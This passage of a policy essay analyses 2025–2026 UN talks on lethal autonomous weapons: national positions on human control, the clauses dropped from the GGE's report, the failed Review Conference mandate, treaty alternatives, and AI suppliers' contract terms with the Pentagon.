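China's ban would cover only weapons that have all five characteristics. A swarm that chose its own targets would still be allowed if its operators could switch it off. Few generals would want a weapon that they could not stop, so China would give up very little. For all other weapons, China asks for "appropriate" human involvement, which could mean a person who supervises without approving each target.

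A few hours before the GGE's report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement created no new legal standards and did not require "constant direct human control over the operation of a weapon system", according to a United Nations transcript.

That alone is compatible with the human decision requirement, which an operator can meet even if the link fails after the command. The statement conflicts with the requirement because Türkiye also wanted to keep autonomous functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being". If those parameters can include a type of target, the weapon can choose the individual targets.

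Türkiye also insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would need neither, since inspectors would examine records of attacks, not the software. But Türkiye opposed treating the GGE's work as a step towards any binding instrument, so less intrusive inspections would probably not persuade it.

### The states that want a treaty

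The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest. For uncrewed weapons aimed at people, this proposal amounts to the human decision requirement, because somebody would have to select each target. It is looser than that requirement for weapons aimed at objects, as the example of the Harpy showed. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged governments to act without delay so that people keep meaningful control over force.

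Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate from the GGE's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) put the number at 76, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the 128. By the middle of the Review Conference in November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put it at 98. The last figure counts states that support a binding instrument, which is not quite the same as being ready to negotiate from a particular draft, so the series somewhat exaggerates the growth.

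None of these numbers measures support for requiring a human decision on each use of force. Under the draft of December 2025, one of a series that the 42 countries had called a sufficient basis for negotiations, states would limit "the number of engagements that LAWS [lethal autonomous weapons systems] can undertake autonomously". A limit of five would let a weapon make five attacks that no person had individually decided on, whereas the norm would allow none.

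| State or body | Must a person decide on each use of force? | Position on a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No, "appropriate levels" of judgement are enough | Prefers a non-binding text |
| Russia | No, each state chooses its own form of control | Sees no case for new restrictions |
| China | No, "appropriate" involvement is enough | In favour, but only when conditions are "ripe" |
| Türkiye | No, control need not be constant or direct | Opposed to a binding one |
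| ICRC | In effect yes, for weapons aimed at people | Wants one urgently |
| Austria and six allies | Left to the negotiations | Wanted a protocol within a year |

### From the December draft to the September report

The GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, revised a "rolling text" throughout the talks. The version of 18 December 2025 fell short of requiring a human decision for each use of force, and the report of 4 September 2026 fell further short. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the Korean news magazine 한겨레21, lists what the report dropped from the chair's June 2026 draft. Most of the dropped clauses were also in the December version.

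| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| How the weapon acts | "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks" | "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Ban on use | No such clause |
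| Attacks that a weapon makes by itself | Limit on their number | No such clause |
| Changes that a weapon makes to its own mission | Human intervention for significant ones | No such clause |
| Making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | States "shall refrain" | No such clause |
| Responsibility | Cannot pass to machines | Cannot pass to machines |
| Inspection by outsiders | None | None |

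#### Control and human judgement

Delegates argued at length over whether the text should say "human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement". According to 한겨레21, Portugal and Pakistan were among those who wanted to keep the first wording, because they feared that the second would allow a machine to exercise the control. Pakistan had explained the difference between the two concepts in September 2025. *Human judgement* is used to decide questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. *Human control* is the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its target.

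According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the old word order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. If Greece is right, the change did limited damage. The word order matters less for the human decision requirement than the fact that neither version ties the judgement to a particular target.

The measures that survived confirm this, because a commander can take all of them before launch. Under the report, states should keep weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, be able to stop a weapon as far as feasible, and guard against automation bias.

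#### What disappeared, and why

The clause on unpredictable effects would have forbidden commanders to use a weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Israel objected that the law requires commanders only to make a reasonable assessment of the expected harm, based on the information available, and does not require them to foresee the weapon's own effects. The United States objected that the clause duplicated another clause, which limited these weapons to lawful uses.

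The American and Israeli objections are hard to reconcile. The American argument suggests that the clause merely repeated existing law, which would have given Israel no reason to fear it, but on Israel's reading of the law the clause was not a repetition. Austria's delegate was puzzled for a different reason. The clause had long been in the text, and no delegation had challenged it.

The chair removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained on 3 September that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have (transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). He suggested that later negotiations could return to the subject. The clause on changes to the mission seems to have been removed last, since Türkiye's statement on 4 September still referred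 to a paragraph on mission parameters.

Human Rights Watch adds that the report dropped references to design, development and ethical considerations. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening provisions that had wide support, but still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria told the preparatory committee that the result was well below its expectations but solid enough to build on.

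#### Accountability without a check

The most important loss for Gubrud and Altmann's proposal was traceability. The December draft did not mention it, but by June the chair had added a requirement that states be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how these weapons operate. Russia, India and Israel complained that terms such as explainability and traceability were unclear. A University of Nottingham representative responded with definitions, describing traceability as the recording, preserving and reconstructing of a weapon's inputs, outputs and actions, which is close to a description of an engagement record.

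According to a United Nations transcript, Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards against unintended attacks, and Mexico said they helped to ensure accountability. Neither term appears in the adopted report. The report gives armies no reason to keep records for these purposes, though they still can.

The report retains a section on responsibility. The December draft had required states to ensure individual accountability and to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that might violate IHL. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one paragraph, probably the one on investigations, to its essence "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Even the December draft would have left each army to investigate itself, as Central Command did after Kunduz and Minab.

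The chair's summary for the preparatory committee lists the report's main contents as a description of the weapons, the law that applies to them, the requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility. It lists nothing like a register, an inspection or a right to see another state's records. Verification was also absent from the December draft, so it was not removed in the final week.

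### The Review Conference

The GGE's report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution won more votes than a milder one in 2025, which received 156 and asked states to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

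These majorities did not help at the conference, which could act only by consensus. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the final document, describes the competing mandates.

| Proposal | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
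| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft in the conference papers | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | A text of undecided legal status | 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding text without waiting for ratification and update it as technology changed. The seven countries replied, in effect, that the GGE had talked long enough and should settle the remaining disputes while negotiating.

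The talks ended shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States and Russia. The final document does not name the objectors. Both countries had opposed binding rules before the talks, so the United States might not have accepted a treaty even without Russia's objections on the last night.

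The conference endorsed the GGE's report and gave the group the new task of writing an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The instrument must set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to autonomous weapons and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It must report to the 2028 meeting of the CCW's parties and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

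This is a modest advance, because the new mandate is for an instrument itself and not only for elements of one, as the old mandate was. But the new mandate does not include the word "negotiate", and the group must again adopt its report by consensus, so a state that blocked a treaty in 2026 can block the recommendation in 2028. The group will meet for 20 days over the two years, fewer than the 25 days that the seven countries wanted in 2027 alone. Its first session opens on 1 March 2027.

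The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity. But even if states had agreed on a protocol based on the September report, it would only have required them to exercise judgement and control. Negotiators would still have had to add the requirement for a human decision on each target and all the means of verifying compliance.

### A treaty without the largest powers

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The General Assembly can also start negotiations by a majority vote. The 163 votes for talks inside the CCW suggest that many states would join talks outside it, although those votes do not commit them to do so.

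The obvious drawback of a treaty is that the United States, Russia, Israel and perhaps China would not join. Japan said in 2024 that it preferred effective rules to binding ones. It argued that rules need the participation of the states with advanced technology. A country facing a neighbour's autonomous drones would gain little protection from a treaty the neighbour had not signed, and might refuse to join for that reason.

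Even a protocol adopted within the CCW would bind only the states that accept it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined its protocol on blinding lasers. Because the CCW works by consensus, the United States or Russia could weaken a new protocol, allow it to pass, and never ratify it.

A smaller treaty could include requirements that the CCW's members are unlikely to accept, such as a human decision on each target, sealed records and inspectors. States that joined could test the recorders on their own drones to find out whether the scheme works. The treaty would not restrain the main producers, but it would provide some evidence on whether inspectors could check human control, which is now disputed.

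Governments can also bind their own forces without waiting for other states. Japan said in 2024 that it had no intention of developing lethal weapons with no human involvement. This is only a statement of intent, and it would allow an autonomous weapon launched by a person, because that person is involved. The American directive is more detailed, but it is a department's policy, which a later administration can rewrite. A statute that required a person to select each target and the army to keep a record would be harder to reverse, and national courts could apply it.

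### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can try to impose a standard through their contracts. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the American military would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any additional restrictions and insisted on "any lawful use", according to the Lieber Institute. OpenAI then reached an agreement with the Pentagon that referred to the existing policy on human control.

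A contract term allowing "any lawful use" permits autonomous weapons that satisfy the directive and the law of war, as long as no law requires a human decision for each attack. The reference to existing policy in OpenAI's agreement adds little unless the contract also prevents the Pentagon from changing that policy.

A company can hold an army to its terms only if it keeps some control over the product, such as the ability to withdraw it or build in refusals. An army that depends on the product has reason to see that control as a threat. Without that control, the company would have to trust the army, because it cannot see what happens in classified operations.

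Anthropic's condition was also narrower than the human decision requirement, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not stop an officer from approving a list of targets in 20 seconds each. A supplier's refusal also removes only one product from the market. If a competitor accepts the customer's terms, the main effect may be that the army uses a different company's software. Conditions like Anthropic's would be more effective if all the leading suppliers adopted them, or if a large buyer demanded them, as in the proposal for African states.

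### Whether practice lowers the standard

The political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), argue that diplomats are not the only people who make norms. Armed forces also make them by developing, testing and using weapons. Applied to human control, the process might work like this:

1. An army automates part of an attack because people are too slow or too few.
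2. Its crews get used to supervising a task that they once performed.
3. Other armies buy similar weapons, and hardly anyone objects.
4. That smaller human role comes to seem normal, and diplomats then write rules that accommodate it.

The ships' guns described earlier fit this account well. They have selected targets automatically for decades, many navies have adopted them, and even Gubrud and Altmann made an exception for them. The two had a good reason, but they were also adapting a strict principle to existing weapons.

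The clauses deleted in September 2026 are weaker evidence of a general decline in standards. They were removed while armies were using more autonomous drones, as one would expect from Bode and Huelss's argument. But the United States has asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, long before the present drone wars, and the consensus rule lets a few reluctant states delete what most others want. Hard bargaining in the last week is enough to explain the deletions.

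More governments asked for a treaty with binding rules while the weapons spread. This is compatible with the argument of Bode and Huelss, who hold that the standards that develop in practice can contradict the principles that governments and the public profess. Militaries can follow those standards in their operating procedures for years while governments continue to profess different principles in speeches.

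Governments and companies accused of leaving the decision to a machine have mostly denied doing so, rather than defending it as acceptable. The Israeli army denied it over its Lavender system, and the manufacturer of the Kargu-2 drone denied it over Libya. These denials suggest that governments and companies still expect condemnation if a machine decides to kill people.

The denials do not show that the standard is still followed. The intelligence officers who described Lavender called themselves a rubber stamp in a process that the army presented in its directives as independent review. If they were right, people still formally made each decision but used less judgement in doing so. This is harder to detect than an openly autonomous weapon, and the wording governments adopted in September would do little to expose it.

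The GGE's next sessions may provide better evidence for or against Bode and Huelss's argument that practice sets the rule. States will probably ask for more exemptions. An exemption for a gun that has only seconds to stop a missile rests on a real limit of human reaction. But if states also exempt drones that search for vehicles over several hours, mainly because many armies already own them, that would support Bode and Huelss's argument.
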